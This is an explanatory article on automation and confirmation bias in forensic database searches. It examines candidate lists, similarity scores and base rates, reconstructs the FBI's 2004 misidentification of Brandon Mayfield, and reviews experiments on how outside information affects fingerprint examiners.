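# Automation and Confirmation Bias When Investigators Rely on Algorithmic Matches

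## How a database search produces a suspect, and where judgement enters

Police and crime laboratories use software to search large collections of fingerprints, faces and DNA profiles for records that resemble a trace from a crime. The software returns the most similar records, and a person then decides whether one of them comes from the same source as the trace. That decision can turn somebody with no other known link to the crime into its main suspect.

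Two biases can affect the decision. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence to fit what one already believes. In one such mistake, the FBI in 2004 wrongly attributed a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints a database search had returned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026.

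### From the trace to the candidate list

A fingerprint search starts with a latent print, which NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012) describes as one a person leaves unintentionally when the ridges of the skin transfer amino acids, proteins and salts to a surface. Latent prints are often small, smudged or distorted, and some overlap other prints. The exemplar, the print used for comparison, is taken from a known person under controlled conditions, by ink or scanner, and is usually much clearer. Face recognition software similarly compares a probe image of an unknown person, typically a frame from a surveillance camera, with a gallery of mugshots, driver's licence photographs or pictures from the internet.

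Judgement enters before the software runs, when an examiner decides whether a latent print holds enough detail to be worth searching. Researchers at CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, studied 20,494 latent print samples that 17 examiners in a Houston laboratory handled in 2018, and the examiners made this decision first each time. In a face search, someone first picks the frame and crops it.

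The software then encodes the image as a compact set of numbers called a template. For fingerprints, the template mainly records minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. For faces, a neural network produces the template. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters so that two pictures of the same person score as more alike and pictures of different people as less alike. Developers keep what the numbers in a face template represent a trade secret. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 203 algorithms for the US standards institute NIST and had to treat each one as a black box.

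Next the software compares the new template with the stored ones, gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the results. The highest-ranked results form the candidate list. Its length depends on a minimum score (the threshold) and a maximum number of candidates. A passport office looking for duplicate applications sets the threshold high, so that most searches return nothing and staff look only at the exceptions. Criminal investigators run few searches and have time to study the results of each one, so they usually set the threshold at zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50.

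A search set to return 50 candidates returns 50 even when the database does not include the person in the picture. Grother and colleagues put the false positive rate of such a system at 100%, because every search for an absent person produces names.

### The examiner's decision and the colleague's check

An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) only supplies the list of candidates. A latent print examiner decides whether any of them match, usually by a four-stage method called ACE-V. During analysis, the examiner studies the latent print and judges whether it is fit for comparison. During comparison, the examiner sets it beside an exemplar. During evaluation, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: individualization (the same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. During verification, a colleague carries out a second examination.

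No fixed number of matching features determines whether two prints match, so examiners use their expertise to judge whether they have seen enough, and they differ. Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Where the examiners found the latent print good enough to support an individualization, they agreed unanimously on only 48% of the pairs that came from the same finger and 33% of the pairs that did not. It was not unusual for one examiner to call a pair inconclusive while another individualized it. When one examiner excluded a pair that another individualized, the exclusion was more often wrong. Examiners made only six false individualizations in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Still, disagreement on this scale leaves considerable room for factors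 other than the ridges to influence a decision.

The professional guidelines that Ulery and colleagues cite require a second examiner to verify individualizations but leave verification optional for exclusions and inconclusive results. In a laboratory that verifies only individualizations, the second examiner knows the first examiner's conclusion before starting, which weakens the check.

A database search ought to give the detective a lead. The Houston laboratory's wording reflects this, since its examiners reported a possible match from the database as a "preliminary AFIS association". In a face search, the person who reviews the list may or may not pass possible hits to a trained examiner. Either way, the detective tends to receive one name, without the 49 others the software returned and without much sense of how close they came.

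### Why a search finds lookalikes

A close non-match is a record from the wrong person that closely resembles the evidence. Searches produce close non-matches because they select for similarity. If detectives suspect an innocent man because he had a motive, his fingerprints will resemble the latent print no more than a stranger's would. An innocent man whom an AFIS search returns was picked out of millions because his prints resemble it. Investigators could therefore reasonably doubt that a close resemblance was a coincidence in the first case, but not in the second. Ulery and colleagues note that this selection may raise the risk of examiner error. They drew their difficult pairs from an FBI database that held prints from more than 58 million people, or 580 million fingers.

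Searching a larger database produces more false candidates. If each comparison is independent of the others, the expected number of false candidates is the false match rate times the number of records. A false match rate of one in a million means that one comparison in a million between two different people scores above the threshold. This rate is realistic, since NIST's one-to-one face tests use it as their default, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

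| Records of other people searched | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

With 10 million records, the investigator can expect about ten wrong people above the threshold. If the true source is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates. If he is not in the database, all ten candidates are wrong, and the list may look no different from usual.

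Real systems can do much better than this on good photographs. Grother and colleagues searched 26.1 million mugshots with the threshold set so that only about one search in 400 for someone not in the gallery returned anybody. They calculated that the leading algorithm made a false match in about one comparison in 10 billion. Surveillance images do not allow such a strict threshold. When the same team used uncontrolled photographs from the internet and allowed one search in 100 for someone not in the gallery to return a false candidate, eight of the algorithms missed between 31% and 38% of the people who were in it. Those algorithms date from 2018 and today's are better, but a stricter threshold still misses some of the right people as it removes wrong ones.

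The assumption that comparisons are independent is also generous, because relatives tend to look alike. In the NIST tests, an identical twin typically scored above even strict thresholds, and in an investigative search the twin of the person in the picture would usually appear first or second on the list. Siblings, parents and children also score higher than strangers. Some false candidates appear on the list because they wear similar glasses or because their hair covers the face in the same way.

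### What a score of 93 means

Many programs print a number beside each candidate. The number measures how alike two templates are, on a scale the developer chose, so a 93 is not a 93% chance that the candidate is the right person, though it looks like one. In NIST's diagram of a face search, the top candidate scores 3.142. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) used mock-up screens with a "biometric confidence score" from 0 to 100. NIST (2019) warns that scores are not comparable across algorithms. It adds that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people, so the best score in a huge database may be high only because of the database's size.

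Even a well-understood score would not be a probability of a match, because that probability also depends on how likely the candidate was before anyone looked at the score. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often such a score comes from a true pair than from a false one. Suppose that 90% of true pairs score 93 or more, and that one false pair in a million does. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.000001, or 900,000. If investigators search 10 million people, with an even chance that the true source is among them, each record starts with a one in 20 million chance of being the source, and a score of 93 or more raises that to about 4%. If a man already had a 1% chance of being the source on other evidence, the same score raises it to about 99.99%.

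The same 93 can therefore mean 4% or near certainty, depending entirely on factors outside the software. The 1% prior must also come from evidence independent of the search. If a detective hears a name from the database and then feels that the man "fits", that feeling does not raise the prior odds.

Low scores can also mislead investigators. A poor picture of the right person can score as low as a good picture of the wrong person, so Grother and colleagues point out that face recognition algorithms are not built to exclude anybody.

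### Automation, contextual and confirmation bias

Contextual bias occurs when case information that should have no bearing on a judgement, such as a suspect's criminal record, influences it. It is easy to confuse with the two biases already described. An examiner shows automation bias if she accepts the top record on a candidate list because the software put it there, without working through the ridges herself. She shows contextual bias if she is undecided about the record until a detective mentions that the man it belongs to has confessed, and she then calls it an individualization. Confirmation bias sets in once she believes that he is the source, wherever the belief came from. She goes back to the latent print, finds features she had not marked before, and attributes a difference between the prints to smudging.

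Automation bias and contextual bias are named for the source of the influence, and confirmation bias for how a belief affects the later handling of evidence. One bias can lead to another. A candidate's high rank on a list may make an examiner believe the candidate is a match and then try to confirm that belief. Her conclusion then becomes context for the colleague who verifies it.

The software is often right, and on hard images it may be better than the person reviewing it, so following it is not in itself a bias. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to favour a technological source over one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a narrower description that suits casework better, in which people follow the tool despite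 available information that would show it to be wrong, because they do not notice that information or do not consider it. On that description, the questions in a disputed case are whether the examiner had the contrary detail in front of her and what she did with it.

The standard account of how people go wrong with automation, Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), divides the errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as accepting a false candidate from a database search. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. In a database search, this happens when the candidate list does not contain the true source and the examiner concludes that the database does not either, or when the true source is far down the list and the examiner only glances at it. Omission errors are harder to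 discover because there is no wrongly accused person to contest them.

Parasuraman and Manzey also considered complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when a person has several tasks and the automated one seems to need no supervision. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, a very different setting from fingerprint examination, but experiments on candidate rank have since found a similar bias among fingerprint examiners. The review's conclusion does not rule out other measures, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced the bias.

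People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it tends to follow when users have seen the tool err. An examiner who has looked through hundreds of useless candidates may dismiss the right one, and an innocent suspect whom that match would have cleared stays under suspicion. De-Arteaga and colleagues found better judgement at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score needed a supervisor's approval. But they could check the scores against the telephone call and the family's records, whereas a print examiner has only two images, one of which the software selected for its likeness to the other.

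The software and the examiner tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, those in which prints from two different people look alike, so the human check is never wholly independent of the search. An examiner who records what she sees in the latent print before opening the candidate list still has her own findings to compare with the search results. If she sees the list first, she can't tell which features she would have found without it, and her agreement adds much less to the evidence than a second opinion should.

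## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error, step by step

In the Mayfield case, an FBI examiner marked features in a latent print before a database search gave him a candidate, and marked them again afterwards. Both sets of markings survive, so investigators could later see how they differed and check them against the finger that really left the print. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which interviewed about 70 people and consulted three outside fingerprint examiners.

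### From the bag to the identification

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. They judged two of the latent prints on the bag good enough to identify someone and numbered them 17 and 20. Two days later they sent images of 14 latent prints from the investigation to the FBI through Interpol.

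Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print units, coded print 17 for the bureau's AFIS, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. To code it, he marked seven of its minutiae on the screen and the direction of the ridge at each one. On March 15 he searched files of criminal arrests, civil records and terrorism suspects, and each search returned up to 20 candidates.

Mayfield's left index fingerprint ranked fourth among the 20 candidates from the criminal file. The file held his prints because he had been arrested as a teenager on a car burglary charge, which was later dismissed. The list gave no names. Green showed the pair of prints to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who thought it looked good. Green then completed his examination and concluded that the prints matched. Following the laboratory's usual practice, he stopped comparing the other candidates on that list.

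John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, verified the identification on March 19. Under the procedures of the time, a verifier knew that a colleague had already identified the print, and only had to write "verified", sign and add the date. Wieners also agreed with the identification, without fully examining the prints himself. The upper left part of the latent, which did not match Mayfield's finger, had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

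At least two other examiners looked at the two prints informally around this time. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. Green showed the prints to the other partly because he was proud of the identification. This examiner worried about several differences and did not think the upper left part was a separate touch. He returned the prints because he lacked time, and may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither man was an official verifier, so the laboratory had no procedure for recording their doubts.

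### The investigation and the Spanish objection

The FBI began 24-hour surveillance of Mayfield on March 19. Agents learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was an Egyptian immigrant and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They secretly searched his home and office but found nothing linking him to the bombings. His passport had expired, and he had no record of recent foreign travel.

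The agents looked for explanations that would fit the fingerprint. They considered whether Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States and somebody else had taken it to Spain, or whether he had travelled under another name. In the affidavit for his arrest, an agent wrote that since no travel records existed in Mayfield's name, he might have used false documents. Versions of this claim were already in drafts from late March, before agents had searched his home. The Inspector General called the inference unfounded. The agents showed confirmation bias by treating missing evidence of a trip as a sign that Mayfield had hidden one.

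On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their comparison of Mayfield's prints with the latents was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints without first asking why, and on April 15 the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid and met about ten Spanish officials on April 21. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but also differences, including in the upper left area and in the shape of the ridges at the bottom of the print. Wieners offered an explanation for each difference.

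Accounts differ on how the meeting ended. Wieners left expecting the Spanish to agree eventually. Two Spanish officials later told the Inspector General that the presentation had impressed them, but that nobody on their side had agreed with it and they had promised only to look again. According to the affidavit, it was believed after the meeting that the Spanish police "felt satisfied" with the identification. The judge took this to mean that they agreed with it, and said so in court on May 17.

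After a reporter called on May 4 about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield would learn of the investigation and flee. Agents arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone to secure his testimony without a criminal charge. Officials did not think they had enough evidence to charge him. Mayfield told the court that the fingerprint was not his, and spent two weeks in jail.

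The judge appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses, formerly of the San Francisco police crime laboratory. Mayfield's lawyers had chosen him from three names the FBI laboratory had recommended. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's and that 16 minutiae corresponded, though he called the comparison "quite difficult".

The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had identified print 17 as the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. They had found documents with his name on them in the ruins of an apartment where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up, and they had his prints on file from an immigration case. Daoud's fingerprint agreed with the latent print at 14 points and also accounted for the upper left area. His thumb matched print 20.

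Mayfield went home on May 20, although the prosecutor told the court that the government still considered the print his. Inside the laboratory, some examiners favoured Mayfield as the source, others favoured Daoud, and others thought the two men's prints overlapped. On May 24 the FBI withdrew the identification and declared the latent print to be of "no value". It did not formally name Daoud as the source until July 16.

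The FBI discovered its error because another police force matched the fingerprint to the correct person. Two years earlier, an FBI unit chief had testified that the bureau made an erroneous identification about once every 11 years. That figure could include only errors that someone had noticed, and the FBI's verifier, its unit chief and the court's own expert all missed this one.

### How the reading of the latent changed

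The Inspector General put the unusual similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints first among the causes of the error. A few days after the identification, Green charted 15 minutiae that he believed the latent and Mayfield's print had in common. FBI examiners later used ten of the same points in the latent to identify Daoud. These ten points lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General's office found no systematic study of how rare this is, but published examples of lookalike prints had shared at most eight or nine such points.

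Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the search could return only close non-matches. Ken Smith, a postal service fingerprint examiner, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors by certified examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 erroneous identifications in that time, all but one involving candidates from a computer search. His count can't give an error rate, because he did not say how many correct identifications came from searches. Even so, it suggests that examiners should take extra care with candidates from a search.

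The second cause was circular reasoning, in which the examiner sees features in the clear exemplar and then finds them in the unclear latent. Five of Green's 15 points matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Green had coded none of the five for the search, and the office's consultants saw little or no support for them in the latent alone. They concluded that the ten real similarities had led him to expect more, and that he found them in blurred areas of the latent, in the positions where they appeared on Mayfield's print.

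The search coding is more direct evidence, because Green did it before he saw Mayfield's print. For six of the coded points, the table shows whether Green thought the ridge ended or split, both before and after he saw it, and what the ridge does on Daoud's finger.

| Point on Green's chart | Coded before the search | Read after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ends | Ends | Splits |
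| 3 | Ends | Ends | Splits |
| 4 | Splits | Ends | Splits |
| 5 | Splits | Ends | Ends |
| 12 | Splits | Ends | Splits |
| 13 | Ends | Splits | Ends |

Green had three of the six right before he saw Mayfield's print and one right afterwards. He also moved the seventh coded point, an ending ridge, down by one ridge, although its original position was correct. In all, he changed five of the seven points, and each change brought his reading of the latent closer to Mayfield's print. Four of the five changes replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

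Changing a reading is not always a mistake. In an unclear print, the type of a point may be an educated guess, and the search software does not distinguish between the two types, so Green had little reason to code them carefully. If he had only been correcting careless coding, though, his changes should have made the points match the finger that left the print more closely. Green told the Inspector General that he ignored his search coding when he made a comparison, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong.

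### Fine detail and explained differences

Green and Wieners also relied on fine features that examiners call level 3 detail, such as pores, the shapes of ridge edges and dots between ridges. (Level 1 is the overall flow of the ridges and level 2 is the minutiae.) Such small features vary even between two impressions of the same finger. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but they appeared only in a rolled print from Mayfield's army service, and not in a flat impression the army took the same day or in his arrest prints.

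None of the level 3 features that the FBI used against Mayfield corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. The examiners had counted the fine details that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributed those that didn't to distortion. Green said he had not looked for usable level 3 detail in the latent until he began comparing it with Mayfield's print. The Inspector General considered this another case of circular reasoning. Stephen Meagher, an FBI unit chief who later identified Daoud, rated the latent's quality at two or three out of ten and found no usable level 3 detail in it.

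The laboratory followed a "one discrepancy rule", under which a single difference between two prints rules out an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. Green attributed the upper left area to a second touch, either by Mayfield, with a part of his finger not recorded on the fingerprint cards, or by somebody else. A gap between that area and the rest of the print could suggest a second touch, but the ridges lined up across the gap, the pressure looked the same on both sides, and nobody could point to the misaligned or crossing ridges that usually reveal a double touch. For Green to be right, the second touch would have had to fit the first almost perfectly by chance.

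Some of the distances between points also differed between the two prints. Two charted points were 1.52 millimetres apart in the latent and 1.09 in Mayfield's print. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting on the bag. The consultants did not accept this because, in roughly the same direction, one distance was longer in the latent than in Mayfield's print and another was shorter.

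The Inspector General found each explanation for the smaller differences plausible, but thought there were too many of them to support an identification the FBI called 100% certain. The similarities were also weak, since five of the 15 points did not exist and Green had identified the type correctly for only three of the other ten. Green and Wieners could recall little about how they had explained most of the differences, and the laboratory had not required them to write anything down.

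The last cause the office listed was the laboratory's response to the Spanish report. The office thought the laboratory should have learned the full basis of the disagreement before repeating its conclusion, and should have given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. It attributed these failures to overconfidence in the superiority of the FBI's examiners.

### Causes the Inspector General rejected or left open

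The FBI at first blamed the poor quality of the digital image and its own lack of access to the bag. The Inspector General rejected both explanations. The image the Spanish police later supplied was only modestly clearer, and seeing the bag would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. Laboratory spokespeople also suggested that Green should have declared the latent print unusable at the start, but the same laboratory later used it to identify Daoud.

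The Inspector General also rejected the explanation that Green had trusted the search technology too much. Members of an international panel of seven fingerprint experts, which the FBI convened in June 2004, thought that the power of the database match and the pressure of a high-profile case had made him expect the prints to match. The Inspector General replied that the examiners knew many searches end without an identification, that Green had searched at least seven other latents from Madrid without making one, and that the system had given him a list instead of a single name. Mayfield was also only fourth on that list. In the FBI's data, more than 90% of identifications from searches involved one of the top three candidates, so an examiner who deferred to the ranking would have been unlikely to choose Mayfield.

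This is a good argument against the simplest form of automation bias, accepting the computer's first choice. But Green could have ignored the ranking and still misjudged the effect of the search. Ten points of agreement are weaker evidence when software has selected the finger from some 470 million because of that agreement. The Inspector General recognised this danger but treated it as part of the prints' similarity, so the dispute with the panel is partly about what to call the problem. On the available evidence, confirmation bias explains more of the error than trust in the machine does.

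The Inspector General's office and the panel also differed on verification. Several panelists thought the later reviews were tainted because the reviewers knew Green's conclusion. The office did not find enough evidence that this knowledge had influenced Massey, who declined an interview and had left no notes. Colleagues described him as independent-minded, and he had waited for Mayfield's original fingerprint cards before deciding. The office also gave weight to Moses's agreement because Moses, as an outside expert, had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI examiner.

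Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than the office made it out to be. The court had asked him to review an existing FBI identification, so although he faced no pressure from colleagues, he knew what experienced examiners had concluded. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The office acknowledged that this might mean verification was catching few errors. The panel was probably right, though nobody can show what Massey would have concluded if he had worked blind.

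The Inspector General found no evidence that the pressure of a terrorism case had caused the error, since Green had been under the same pressure with the other latents and had not identified them. It did find a risk in how the laboratory handled inconclusive comparisons. Examiners who could neither identify nor exclude a person usually declared the latent "no value", so investigators never heard about the possible suspect. In a mass murder case, an examiner might feel pushed towards an identification to avoid losing the lead.

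Mayfield's religion played no part in the original identification, because the examiners did not know it. By the time of the Spanish report, they had learned about his religion, his former client and his contacts with suspected terrorists. One examiner admitted that if the match had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error. The Inspector General concluded that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield, including his religion, had probably contributed to their failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence. This was contextual bias, and the information that caused it came from an investigation that the fingerprint match had started.

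### Recommendations and reforms

The examiners had broken no written rule. The documents that governed their work came to 11 pages, and nothing in them forbade circular reasoning or the selective use of fine detail. In its chapter on the aftermath, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, the office dismissed the FBI's early explanation of "human error" as unenlightening, since four examiners had made the same mistake. It recommended several changes to the laboratory's procedures:

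- An examiner should be as certain of the explanation for each difference as of the identification itself.
- Examiners should use level 3 detail only in sufficiently clear latents, and should check it against every available print of the suspect.
- When another laboratory disagrees, the FBI should find out why and have new examiners repeat the whole examination.
- Examiners should be free to report an inconclusive result when they can neither identify nor exclude somebody.

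The office also asked the FBI to review earlier cases in which a suspect's identification was based on a single latent print from a database search.

The FBI had already set up seven teams, with no members from the latent print units, to review its practices. The teams proposed that examiners record the similarities and differences behind each conclusion, and a senior laboratory official said the FBI would adopt all of the teams' recommendations. The Inspector General reported that by March 2006 the laboratory had announced more detailed procedures, fuller documentation and blind verification that would include decoy pairs of prints from different people. It was also funding research into more objective criteria for an identification.

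The Inspector General saw a gap in the documentation plan, which would make examiners record the features they had relied on but not what they had seen in the latent before they looked at an exemplar. An examiner could therefore chart 15 matching points, as Green did, without revealing that they had found some of them only after starting the comparison. The office recommended recording the latent's features first, where feasible, and giving less weight to any found later. It acknowledged that this could waste time on the many searches that end without an identification, and warned that the new documentation would require more examiners or fewer cases.

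## Experiments on examiners who receive outside information

The Mayfield error had several causes, and nobody can rerun the case with one of them removed. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, tested one possible cause on its own. They gave examiners prints that those examiners had judged years earlier and changed only the case information that came with them. The ridges were identical both times, so any change in judgment had to come from something else, but not necessarily from the new information. This makes the results harder to interpret than most accounts of them suggest.

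### Five examiners and the "Mayfield" prints

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had signed a form agreeing to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

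A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair of prints and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation. None of the five knew what Mayfield's print looked like. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints.

One of the five examiners again called the pair a match, three called it a definite non-match, and one decided that it held too little information for a conclusion. Four had therefore changed their decisions. Charlton had expected no changes and had urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

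The Mayfield story was about as strong as context can be. It practically gave examiners the answer, because the FBI's identification was widely known to be wrong, whereas a confession only makes a match more likely. Curley, Munro and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the experiment also had no control group. No examiner re-judged an old pair without the story, so the result can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

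Dror and colleagues defended the small sample by arguing that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the extra ones had changed a decision, about 10% would still have been susceptible. That figure assumes that the story caused all four changes.

### Confessions, alibis and pairs with no story

Dror and Charlton included control pairs in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011), lists every decision from the experiment. Six certified examiners, all with at least five years' experience of latent prints, each re-judged eight pairs from their own old cases, four they had identified and four they had excluded. Two outside experts confirmed the old decisions and rated half of the pairs as difficult.

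Half of the pairs came with minimal instructions, and the others came with an everyday detail that contradicted the examiner's earlier decision. For example, the examiner might be told that the suspect had confessed if the earlier decision was an exclusion, or that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime if the pair had been identified as a match.

| Old decision | Added information | Difficult pairs changed | Easier pairs changed |
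|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Identification | Suggested exclusion | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion | Suggested identification | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The examiners changed six of the 48 decisions, or 12.5%. They changed four of 24 (16.7%) when they had the added information and two of 24 (8.3%) when they did not. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 comparisons, at least four would have involved added information about one time in three. By itself, the experiment is weak evidence that the added information affected the examiners' decisions.

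The direction of the changes is more informative. With added information, examiners changed four of 12 old identifications, three to exclusions and one to "cannot decide". Without it, they changed one of 12, though a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. None of the 12 old exclusions changed when examiners received information pointing towards guilt. One examiner did switch from exclusion to identification, the kind of change that could put an innocent person in prison, but on a pair with no added information.

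One examiner made three of the changes, three examiners made one each, and two made none. Only three of the six changed a decision when they saw their old prints with new context, because the fourth examiner who changed a decision did so only on a control pair. Pacific Standard incorrectly reported the number as four.

Charlton warns that the control pairs were not free of context. Before the test, the head of each laboratory told the examiners that their answers would go to an assessment project about problematic prints. That alone might make an examiner hesitate over an old identification.

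### How often examiners change their minds anyway

Two changes in 24 is a very small baseline, and Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) supply a much larger one in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 of the 169 examiners from their earlier accuracy study after about seven months, giving each 25 pairs from the first test. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before and received no case information.

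The researchers define repeatability as one examiner reaching the same decision twice, and reproducibility as two examiners reaching the same decision. In a random selection of matching pairs, examiners repeated 236 of 265 identifications (89.1%). They changed 20 of the others to no conclusion and nine to exclusions. For pairs from different fingers, they repeated 426 of 470 exclusions (90.6%) and changed none of the rest to an identification. Repeatability and reproducibility were both much lower for comparisons that examiners rated difficult.

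| Decision | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |

Most of the changes were to or from an inconclusive answer, and they were concentrated on pairs that examiners also disagreed about with one another. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases, in which the examiner has to choose a category when the evidence is close to the line between two.

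Ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain the result of the confession and alibi experiment by Dror and his colleagues. Half of the pairs in that experiment were difficult. At the rates Ulery found, examiners would change about five decisions in 24 such pairs without any outside information, and the examiners who received it changed four.

Ordinary inconsistency does not explain the Mayfield experiment nearly as well. If examiners abandon 11% of their identifications anyway, the chance that at least four out of five would do so is less than one in a thousand. Charlton's thesis describes the pairs as difficult matches, so 31% may be the fairer rate, which raises the chance to about 3.5%. The kind of change also suggests that the story the examiners were told had an effect. Ulery's examiners mostly changed from an identification to no conclusion, whereas three of Dror's five changed to a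 definite exclusion.

These comparisons are rough, because the two teams chose their prints differently and Ulery's examiners rated the difficulty themselves. Dror's examiners also had about five years to change their standards, while Ulery's had seven months, but the longer gap may matter little. When Ulery's examiners judged whether a latent was good enough to support an identification, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions within days and 89.7% after seven months.

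The baseline also undermines the calculation Dror and colleagues used to defend their sample, because their hypothetical 10% is no higher than the share of identifications that Ulery's examiners abandoned without receiving any outside information.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) ran a much larger experiment with 70 volunteers from the Metropolitan Police in London. According to a set of student notes, Coggle's *Hall & Player (2008)*, 58 were active examiners and 12 were managers, with an average of 11 years' experience. Hall and Player placed an ambiguous print from a known finger on the corner of a £50 note and asked the volunteers to compare it with a full set of prints. They told half the volunteers that the case was a forgery and the other half that it was a murder.

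The examiners felt that the case details had affected their decisions, but the decisions were consistent across the two groups. *A biased opinion*, an experiment on trained students, summarizes the criticisms. Dror questioned whether all the volunteers had noticed the story, and another critic, Saks, suggested that they could have talked to one another and given the manipulation away. The volunteers also knew they were in a study. The sample was large for this field but could reliably reveal only a large effect. If half of one group would have identified the print, the other group's rate would have had to differ by about 33 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

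Hall and Player tested whether emotion affects examiners by comparing a murder case with a forgery case. A murder is more upsetting, but the type of crime does not make it more likely that the suspect left the print. Their result therefore does not conflict with the idea that examiners are influenced by information that points to an answer.

Studies of less experienced people have found that the seriousness of a crime can affect how they judge prints. *A biased opinion* describes an experiment in which Searston, Tangen and Eva gave students prints from minor and serious cases. The students said "match" more often in the serious cases but were no better or worse at telling matching prints from different ones, which means they needed less evidence to call a match. The paper also describes an experiment by Earwaker and colleagues, in which participants accepted more poor-quality prints for comparison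 when the crime was a murder than when it was a theft from a car.

José Kerstholt and colleagues looked for contextual bias in other kinds of evidence. According to Curley and colleagues, Kerstholt's team found that outside information had no effect on examiners' assessments of shoeprints or their decisions about whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. The team then compared the first and second examiners' conclusions in real firearms cases. They expected the first examiner, who knew more about the case, to show more bias, but the second examiner was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullet, which case information cannot easily explain.

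A colleague's opinion may influence an examiner more than the case details do. The Forensic Resource Counsel summarises a field study of bullet and cartridge case comparisons in which reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of proposed conclusions when they worked blind and 12.5% when they did not.

Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, also found that case information had no measurable effect on examiners' decisions. They gave examiners and students fingerprints and shoeprints to compare, with either a full case summary, a summary without the irrelevant details, or no summary. The examiners were more accurate than the students on fingerprints but not significantly so on shoeprints, so student results may be a poor guide to how fingerprint examiners behave.

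### What the reviews found

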